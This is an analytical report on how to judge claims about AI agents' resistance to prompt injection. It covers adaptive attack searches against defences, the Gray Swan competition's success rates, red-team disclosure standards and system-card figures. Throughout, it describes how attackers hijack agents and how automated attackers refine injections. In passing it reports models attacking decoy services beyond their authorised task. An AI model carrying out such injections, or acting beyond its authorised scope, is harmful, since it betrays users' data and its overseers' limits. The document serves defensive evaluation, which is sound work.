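Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work on military ciphers in 1883, security researchers have assumed that the attacker knows the design, so that a test result doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance of it. A defence may rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but they must need more than current technology can provide, and a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

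The results also suggest that the attacks needed far fewer queries and much less knowledge of the defences than the assumptions allow. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. The attack on MELON worked 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON, and the competition's organisers didn't tell participants which defences they faced.

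The objection is partly right, because the search had more information than a stranger who sends an email and waits. When attacking filters, for example, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker can partly make up for this by buying the same email assistant, testing messages on their own inbox and sending the victim only the one that worked, though they probably still couldn't see the filter's scores.

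The attacker's 96% success rate is per scenario, not per email, with up to 800 tries at each scenario. If most hostile emails come from people who send one and move on, that rate is consistent with a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 succeed. But it contradicts the claim if many senders have tested their attacks beforehand. A seller who expects only weak attackers should say so in the threat model, so that the buyer can decide whether to believe it.

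### What filters are still good for

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. PIGuard's results support this view, since it stopped the static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro completely and made the attacker's search longer. The other three filters let through between half and almost all of the static attacks that succeeded without them. In the competition, people's submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of the six models. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because people chose what to submit, but it doesn't suggest that PromptGuard helped.

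Filters can also make an agent complete fewer of the user's tasks. With PIGuard or Protect AI, the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss with PIGuard on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, but under attack the share of user tasks completed fell from 44% to 34%. A filter that discards a whole document because of one planted sentence also removes the information the user needed.

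For the email assistant, a filter could reduce the number of crude attacks that reach the model, and its alerts could warn the operator that someone is probing. But the seller shouldn't use the filter to justify a claim that private mail cannot leave.

### Coding assistants as attackers

Adaptive testing used to require experts to design an attack for each defence. In 2026, researchers began handing part of this work to coding agents. *Claudini* (2026) describes giving agents such as Claude Code and Codex a library of more than 30 attack methods. The agent repeatedly reads earlier results, uses them to write a new method and tests it on a fixed computing budget.

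The best resulting method succeeded in 100% of attempts against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agent had developed the new method on three smaller, unrelated models. However, the attacker had full access to the model's internals and only had to make it output one particular word, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could make a deployed agent send an email. Most of the progress came from recombining known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. The researchers argue that this kind of automated attack should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

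*AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to jailbreaks, with a coding agent that rewrites an attack program and keeps the changes that raise its score. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), a cheap open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, devises attacks against a more capable closed model, a pairing the researchers chose because it is closer to the practical threat. As such tools spread, it becomes harder to argue that only a well-funded expert could mount an adaptive attack, or that developers can't afford to test against one.

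### Defences that claim to resist adaptive attacks

Some developers tested their 2026 defences against adaptive attacks themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RETA in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. RETA trains an agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. An attacker can change how an injection looks but not what the user asked for, so this check should be harder to evade than a filter. The developers report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

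PIPETTE, a later defence from the same group, uses a similar check with a different training method. Its developers tested it with two automated searches that had about 250 attempts per task. The table gives results for the stronger search on 40 AgentDojo tasks.

| Model | Attack success without PIPETTE | Attack success with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
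| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The improvements are large, and the agents kept completing ordinary tasks at close to their original rates. How much these improvements support a claim about determined attackers depends on what "adaptive" means. He and colleagues point out that it can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works or one who revises the attack after watching it fail. Against MELON, attackers who only revised their attacks succeeded 76% of the time, while those who also knew the design succeeded 95% of the time. The searches against PIPETTE revised their attacks but had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE.

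PIPETTE's developers also used a weak attacker. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote their injections, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the PIPETTE tests, the stronger search succeeded only 12.5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% of the time. The two tests used different versions of MetaSecAlign, and the smaller version runs on a model that completes few tasks of any kind, so the attacker may not explain the whole difference. Still, PIPETTE has not been tested against the attacker that defeated the twelve earlier defences, and its developers acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

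### Counting attacks does not measure coverage

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the agent to resist them. A seller may then advertise that the agent was trained on thousands of attacks. The PIPETTE study tested whether training on more attacks makes the defence stronger.

The researchers used RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), two existing tools that train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. They did the same with PIPETTE's own attack tool. The last column shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

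| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| PIPETTE's tool | 71% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection of attacks was larger than RL-Hammer's but produced a weaker defence. The largest collection produced the strongest defence, so the number of attacks doesn't predict how strong the defence will be.

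He and colleagues think variety matters more. An attack tool that finds a working trick can keep collecting rewards by repeating it on task after task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE's tool instead sorts successful attacks by technique, and gives an extra reward for one that doesn't fit any technique found so far.

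To check this, He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each collection explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.2 and PISmith's also stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. A language model assigned the scores, and nobody has compared them with human judgement. The researchers don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

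The experiment was also small. The researchers repeated the comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but the gap was only one or two tasks in every combination except the one in the table. The researchers had picked the 40 test tasks because static attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the hijacking rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The results are enough to reject a count of attacks as a measure of security, but not to establish how much variety a collection needs.

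Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a vendor for three other figures: the number of different techniques tested, the agent's results against an attacker who gets hundreds of tries, and the share of users' tasks the agent still completes after retraining.

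## The Gray Swan competition and the weight of red-team tests

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a system fail. Buyers often see only a one-line summary of the results, such as "an outside team made no critical findings". A public competition held in late 2025 shows how much such a summary can leave out, because its organisers published their rules, counts and the limits of their results.

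Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells software to protect them, ran the competition, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks, attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or online shopping in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8.

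### What counted as a successful attack

Each scenario opened with a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. Participants could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file, and the agent then carried on with the task. In one scenario, the user asked whether any emails were urgent, and participants tried to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

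In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it gave any sign of the attack. The organisers added this second check because users tend to read only the final answer and can miss an attack that leaves no trace there. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

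### Choosing the denominator

Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and ask for a verdict only if they wanted one. Without exact duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. This gives two success rates:

8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2% of attempts

8,648 ÷ 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions

Both are correct, and a seller could quote whichever suits the argument. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, differ even more. It fell to 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. (The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round that the organisers left out of the results.)

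| Figure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| 3.2% of attempts | How often did a single try work, averaged over all participants and models? |
| 12.8% of submissions | How often did the judges accept an attack that a participant had chosen to submit? |
| 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 | How often did a single try work on this model? |
| 13 of 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5 | In how many situations could a motivated crowd find at least one attack that worked? |

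The email assistant's owner needs something like the third figure to estimate losses from strangers who each send one hostile message. The fourth is more relevant if a determined attacker is targeting the owner. The second depends so much on when participants decided to submit that it is a poor measure of any agent's security.

The success rate in Gray Swan's previous large contest also depends on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The summary of Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a success rate of 100%, which is the share of agents that failed at least once, and also reports one violation in every 25 chats.

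The average success rate per attempt also hides how unevenly the successes were spread across scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have had about a 20% chance (0.995³²⁴) of remaining unbroken, and participants should have broken about 30 of the 37. They broke 13, so some scenarios were much easier than others or attracted much more effort. A buyer whose use resembles one of the easy scenarios faces a risk far higher than 0.5% per attempt.

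The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its final answer hid the attack well enough to pass the check only 23.7% of the time. Dividing its 0.5% rate by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% is the relevant figure for a claim that private mail will not reach a stranger, because the stranger has the mail even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards.

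### More attempts kept producing more successes

For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes this to mean that more effort always produced more breaks. Participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended, but they may not have kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words and score again with the same idea.

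Some participants did reuse ideas widely. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks by one person that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They succeeded because the models accepted a claim to special authority made in untrusted text.

### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

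Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. It may also be that only the best attackers beat Opus 4.5, and their attacks would have worked on most models anyway. And participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have made transfer look more common than it is. Under all three explanations, testers should use attacks that worked on models at least as resistant as the one under test.

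To avoid helping criminals, Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. This was responsible, but a seller who ran them on one of those closed models would see a success rate near zero, almost entirely because the attacks had been selected for failing on it. The result would carry practically no weight, however large and realistic the competition that produced the attacks.

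### Why the results are not a worst case

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing an assistant would usually have neither advantage. The organisers also asked model providers to turn off protective filters where they could.

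Other features of the contest pushed the rates down. Participants had one turn, so they couldn't build on the agent's reply, and most scenarios required concealment. The average also includes beginners' practice attempts, so it isn't an upper bound on what the most skilled participants would achieve. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is therefore neither a worst case nor an estimate of what happens in an ordinary inbox. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

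The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Participants were free to choose their targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. But the organisers hid the models' names and showed them to each participant in a different random order. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the rates were not clearly related to the number of attackers. However, most models, including Opus 4.5, ran without the reasoning step they often use in products. The two versions of Kimi K2 suggest that this step may help a little, since transferred attacks succeeded on 30% of tries with it and 35% without.

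Attacks also succeeded more often on agents with everyday tools (4.8% of attempts) than on coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that realism explains part of the gap, because they built the coding scenarios from records of real sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. If so, the competition may overstate the risk for an email assistant.

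### What a red-team report has to disclose

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether fewer than 1 in 10,000 hostile emails succeed against an assistant. A strong system just about meets this standard, while 0.5% of attempts succeed against a weak one, as they did against Opus 4.5 in the competition. If a red team attacks the product and every attempt fails, the weight of that result depends on the number of attempts, assuming they are independent.

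| | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strong system shows no failure | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that a weak system shows no failure | 61% | 0.7% |
| Evidential weight of "no findings" | 1.6 | 136 |
| Belief that the system is strong (30% before) | 41% | 98% |

A sales brochure would describe both tests in the same words, so a buyer who doesn't know the number of attempts cannot tell whether that description is a good reason to change their mind.

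The number of attempts, or of hours if attempts weren't counted, is only useful alongside information about the testers' skill. If their attacks work a tenth as often as those in the competition, 1,000 of their attempts are worth only as much as 100 of the competitors'. Job titles are a poor guide to skill. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. A list of what the testers have broken before would be more useful, preferably with their success rate on the same test against a system known to be weak.

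The testers' access affects both how hard the attack is and what the result can show. The report should specify what the testers could see and write, whether they could watch the agent respond, and which filters and permissions were active. The filter settings matter because a test with the filters off gives little evidence of how well they work, and one with them on may give little evidence about the model.

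Incentives determine what testers look for. In a 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave prizes for finding many breaks, which rewards repeating a trick that works, and for being the first to break a particular combination of model and behaviour, which rewards looking somewhere new. A red team on a flat fee has no financial reason to continue once its early attempts find nothing. Thequalities of a test also depend on how much testers can earn. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a security engineer who had taken on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Payment at that level attracts enthusiasts, but a stolen corporate mailbox may be worth much more to a criminal.

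The report should state the stopping rule separately. In the competition, successes rose in proportion to attempts, so stopping after half as many attempts would have produced about half as many successes. The number of findings therefore depends partly on when testing stops. Announcing a fixed end date or number of attempts beforehand prevents the seller from ending the test when few attacks happen to be succeeding.

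Judging rules determine which failures count as findings. OpenAI runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems in its products. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), a hijacked agent qualifies only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half of the time. This sensibly filters out unrepeatable reports, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in three. Someone who sends that attack ten times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent. A report of "no critical findings" can exclude even more, so it needs to define "critical" and list the findings that were judged less serious.

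Finally, the report should state whether the testers attacked the system again after the developer fixed what they had found. Repeating the old attack once is not enough, because attacks don't work every time. Many successful attacks in the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun after a useless fix has a 50% chance of failing and making the fix look effective. The chance that five reruns all fail is about 3%. Even then, the result covers only that attack, so the testers also need time to look for a variant that gets round the fix.

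Without these details, a buyer can't rule out that "no critical findings" came from a few unskilled people who tried a hundred things and stopped. The result should then change the buyer's belief by about as much as the left-hand column of the table shows, or less.

### Later rounds and the bounty on finished products

The models from the 2025 competition are no longer current, and Gray Swan has held several rounds since. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, an AI developer that took part with its model Beam, lists one round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August.

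In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that it offered $300,000, had Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors, and released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. Participants attacked agents in the harnesses that real products use. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public platform have their safeguards on. The new contest is therefore better evidence about finished products than the 2025 one, but lower attack success rates than in 2025 wouldn't show that the models themselves had improved.

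The attackers may have changed as well. Fredrikson said that setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The platform's online community had about 15,000 members in October, but many of them may be unable to attack a modern agent. If the number of capable attackers falls while models improve, both changes lower the success rate, and we can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

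The Beam report confirms that Beam took part in the October contest but gives no result from it. Taking part suggests good faith but doesn't show that Beam is secure. The report gives more information about tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade's prompt injections rarely worked on any one attempt, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection publishes the success rates per attempt and per scenario and explains the difference, which most one-line assurances don't do.

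### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own test results (Gray Swan, 2026). It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 model releases. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This avoids one of AgentDojo's weaknesses, though it also prevents outsiders from checking the items for faults.

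The tracker's benchmarks use different units. It measures misuse in chemistry and biology by the chance of a break in one attempt, and cheating on tasks by the share of runs in which the agent cheated. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the chance of a compromise within 15 attacks, which ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

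The 2.3% for the best model of late 2026 isn't directly comparable with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the best model of 2025, because the first is the success rate within 15 attacks and the second is the rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a rate of 0.5% per attempt gives a chance of at least one success in 15 of 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%, while 2.3% within 15 attacks corresponds to about 0.16% per attack. Even these converted figures aren't a fair comparison, because the scenarios, attackers and success criteria differ.

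*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably, instead of by success rate. Jailbreaking has no direct bearing on the email assistant, but it would be useful to measure prompt injection by cost too, because a buyer could compare that cost with what an attacker stands to gain.

### Can Gray Swan judge its own customers?

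Gray Swan earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among Gray Swan's customers, and notes that Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When it raised $40 million in May, Gray Swan (2026) advertised that 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks, had cited its work.

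These ties could make the company reluctant to embarrass a customer. It also has the opposite incentive, because it sells protection against prompt injection and companies that fear such attacks are more likely to buy it. In an article on the competition, Dziemian warns that users cannot protect themselves from attacks they can't see, then ends by inviting the reader to schedule a demonstration of Gray Swan's products. A buyer should keep this incentive in mind when reading the company's general claims about how serious the problem is, but it is not a reason to distrust the counts.

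The competition's ranking also deserves scrutiny because Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the contest and commented on its design and the paper, and several of its employees are among the authors. But the design left little room for favouritism. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, code checked most of the harmful actions, and the British and American government institutes commented on the scoring and received the full data. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the American institute, CAISI, repeats the main findings. This is weaker than an independent confirmation, because CAISI staff helped with the analysis and co-wrote the competition paper.

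In the tracker, an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. This is slight evidence against simple favouritism.

Customers may also learn to pass Gray Swan's tests in particular. After the competition, the company gave participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones to train against. It holds back the rest to keep future tests fair. But later tests draw on the same community of attackers, and the laboratories have now seen those attackers' favourite techniques. A laboratory may therefore improve more on these tests than against unfamiliar attackers. Results from a tester that uses different attackers would help show how much of the improvement carries over.

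Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over them and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy. It contrasts these with the private evaluations it runs for laboratories. According to Kahn, some of the private work uses models without safeguards and testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements. "Tested by Gray Swan" can refer to either kind, so a buyer should ask who paid for the test and who decided which results to publish.

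The conflict is greatest when the product under test is Gray Swan's own. The company told participants on the page for its 2025 contest *Agent Red Teaming* that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes now reports that Gray Swan uses data from the platform to train both Shade and Cygnal, a filter it sells to block harmful answers and tool calls. A filter trained on these attackers' data will probably do better against them than against others, so an email assistant protected by Cygnal needs a red team from outside Gray Swan's platform.

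## Prompt injection figures in developers' system cards

Developers also test their own models for prompt injection and publish the results in the system cards for new releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives more than a dozen attack success rates for that model, ranging from 0% to 32.5%. These rates can all be accurate because they differ in what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had, which safeguards were on, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.

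### Surfaces, attempts and safeguards

A surface is a kind of software in which an agent reads untrusted text and acts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on three surfaces: coding tools, a computer desktop and a web browser. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, generated the attacks for coding and computer use, and professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks.

Anthropic ran each test with and without safeguards. For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes, which inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. For browser use, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The table gives results with the model's reasoning turned on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

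| Surface and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
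| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards protected Opus 4.8 almost completely in the browser but did not clearly change the number of computer-use scenarios in which an attack succeeded. A browser figure is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent that operates a desktop resists prompt injection.

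Neither browser column describes every customer's setup. Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always uses at least the probes, and turned them off only to test the model without them. Customers who use Cowork without auto mode have the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser figure for that setting. Safeguards also vary in quality. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A seller who reports only that safeguards were on could mean either version.

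Turning off reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on an unprotected Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

The coding figures are also limited because the attacker optimised its attacks on earlier models and then used them on the new ones. The low rate for Opus 5 shows that those attacks transfer badly to it, but an attacker who optimised against Opus 5 itself would probably succeed more often.

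Anthropic also reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which uses 1,130 attacks from a competition held in early 2026. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. These results are also for transferred attacks, since Opus 5 did not exist when the competitors wrote the attacks.

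Comparing old cards with new ones is risky because the tests change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that, with reasoning on, no computer-use attack succeeded after 200 attempts. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. The newer model may have been easier to attack, or the test may have become harder, since Anthropic had announced after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger attacks. Comparisons within one card are safer because the developer has usually run the same attacks on the old and new models.

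### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Results for Opus 4.5 can test this formula, because Gray Swan measured the model's resistance to 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an older benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time.

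| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7%, if independent | Reported | Predicted if 37% of scenarios are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100. It treats every scenario as equally risky, at 4.7%, but some are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%. An attacker who keeps trying soon succeeds in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios but never succeeds in the rest, so the success rate levels off at 63%. The last column of the table shows how well this model matches the reported figures.

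That doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are immune. Other mixtures would fit three data points about as well, including one in which attacks on the hardest scenarios succeed so rarely that it would take thousands of attempts to see a success. The curve would also flatten if the attacks were similar to one another, because an attacker who rewords a failed idea will probably fail again.

The browser results for Opus 5 show the same kind of unevenness as Gray Swan's 2025 competition. If every attempt had carried the average 3.70% chance of success, the red-teamers should have broken about 40 of the 129 environments. They broke 11, and about 43% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded.

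Converting a rate for many attempts back into a rate for one attempt produces the opposite error, a figure that is too low. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, that would mean 1.5% per attempt, but the measured rate for one attempt was 3.1%. The 0.16% per attack that the same conversion gave for Gemini 4 Argon in the previous section is probably too low as well. Buyers should ask for a rate measured at the number of attempts they expect attackers to make, and use the formula only as a rough check.

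They should also ask for safeguard results at high numbers of attempts. In the computer-use test in the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about a third, from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios with the safeguards on and 85.7% with them off. That difference is probably due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with 13 and 12 scenarios out of 14, but it means the safeguards gave no visible protection against a persistent attacker.

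### What zero successes in 129 environments can show

Zero successes do not imply a success rate of zero. If an attack has a chance p of succeeding in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that such a result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With 129 trials it gives about 2.3%. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of environments, a test of 129 environments would still have a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. If they succeeded in 1%, the chance would be 27%, so a perfect score is compatible with a 1% failure rate.

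The number of environments is a better value for n than the number of attempts. The red-teamers made ten attempts in each environment, or 1,290 in all, and 3 ÷ 1,290 is only about 0.23%, but that calculation treats attempts in the same environment as independent trials. The results without safeguards show that they aren't, because every success fell in the same 11 environments.

Even 129 is probably too high a count of different tests. One developer curated the environments, and testers tend to reuse techniques that have worked before, as they did in Gray Swan's competition. If auto mode recognises a common technique, it may pass dozens of environments for the same reason. If the 129 environments amount to only 30 different tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10%.

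The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. Anthropic instead selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack. This makes the test harsher than ordinary use, because an agent on the real web will often miss a planted instruction. But a real attacker may make more than ten attempts, use a technique invented after the test, or target a website unlike any of the 129. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the success rate in Anthropic's environments more precisely.

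OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test of whether models stay within their authorised task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on decoy services 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two such services during unusually hard tasks, and that the zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

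### Has Opus 5 solved prompt injection in the browser?

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than Anthropic's own claim, which is only that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus-class model. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) also treats the same results more modestly, as an improvement.

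There are good reasons to take the result seriously. Professional red-teamers had ten attempts in each environment, and Anthropic had kept the environments out of training. A program, rather than a language model, checked whether each attack had worked. The same attacks succeeded in 81 environments when Opus 4.8 ran without safeguards, but in only one with auto mode on. Because the unprotected model failed so often, the result with auto mode on is some evidence that the safeguards work. The static attacks gave no such evidence about defences for GPT-5 Mini, because they never succeeded against it even without a defence.

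Anthropic adds that its tests of this kind favour the attacker, because repeated attempts on a real target make detection more likely. But an attacker can practise elsewhere, and so doesn't need unlimited attempts on the real target. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a trial that showed this. OpenAI aimed GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections, at an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut one item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The trial doesn't show how Opus 5 would fare against such an attack.

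A stronger objection is that auto mode accounts for most of Opus 5's 0% result. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and 0% of the time with auto mode on. The Decoder notes that, without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had a lower attack success rate (0.93%) than Opus 5 (3.70%). The 3.70% rate is the relevant one for a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 and doesn't use auto mode.

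Anthropic says auto mode's two layers fail independently because the probes inspect what comes in and the classifier inspects what the agent is about to do. Placing them at different points helps but doesn't guarantee statistical independence. If each layer missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 5% would if both layers missed the same attacks. An attack that looks harmless at both points is the most likely to evade both layers. For example, the resignation letter in the Atlas demonstration went out as an ordinary email to a colleague, which a classifier looking for dangerous actions might well allow.

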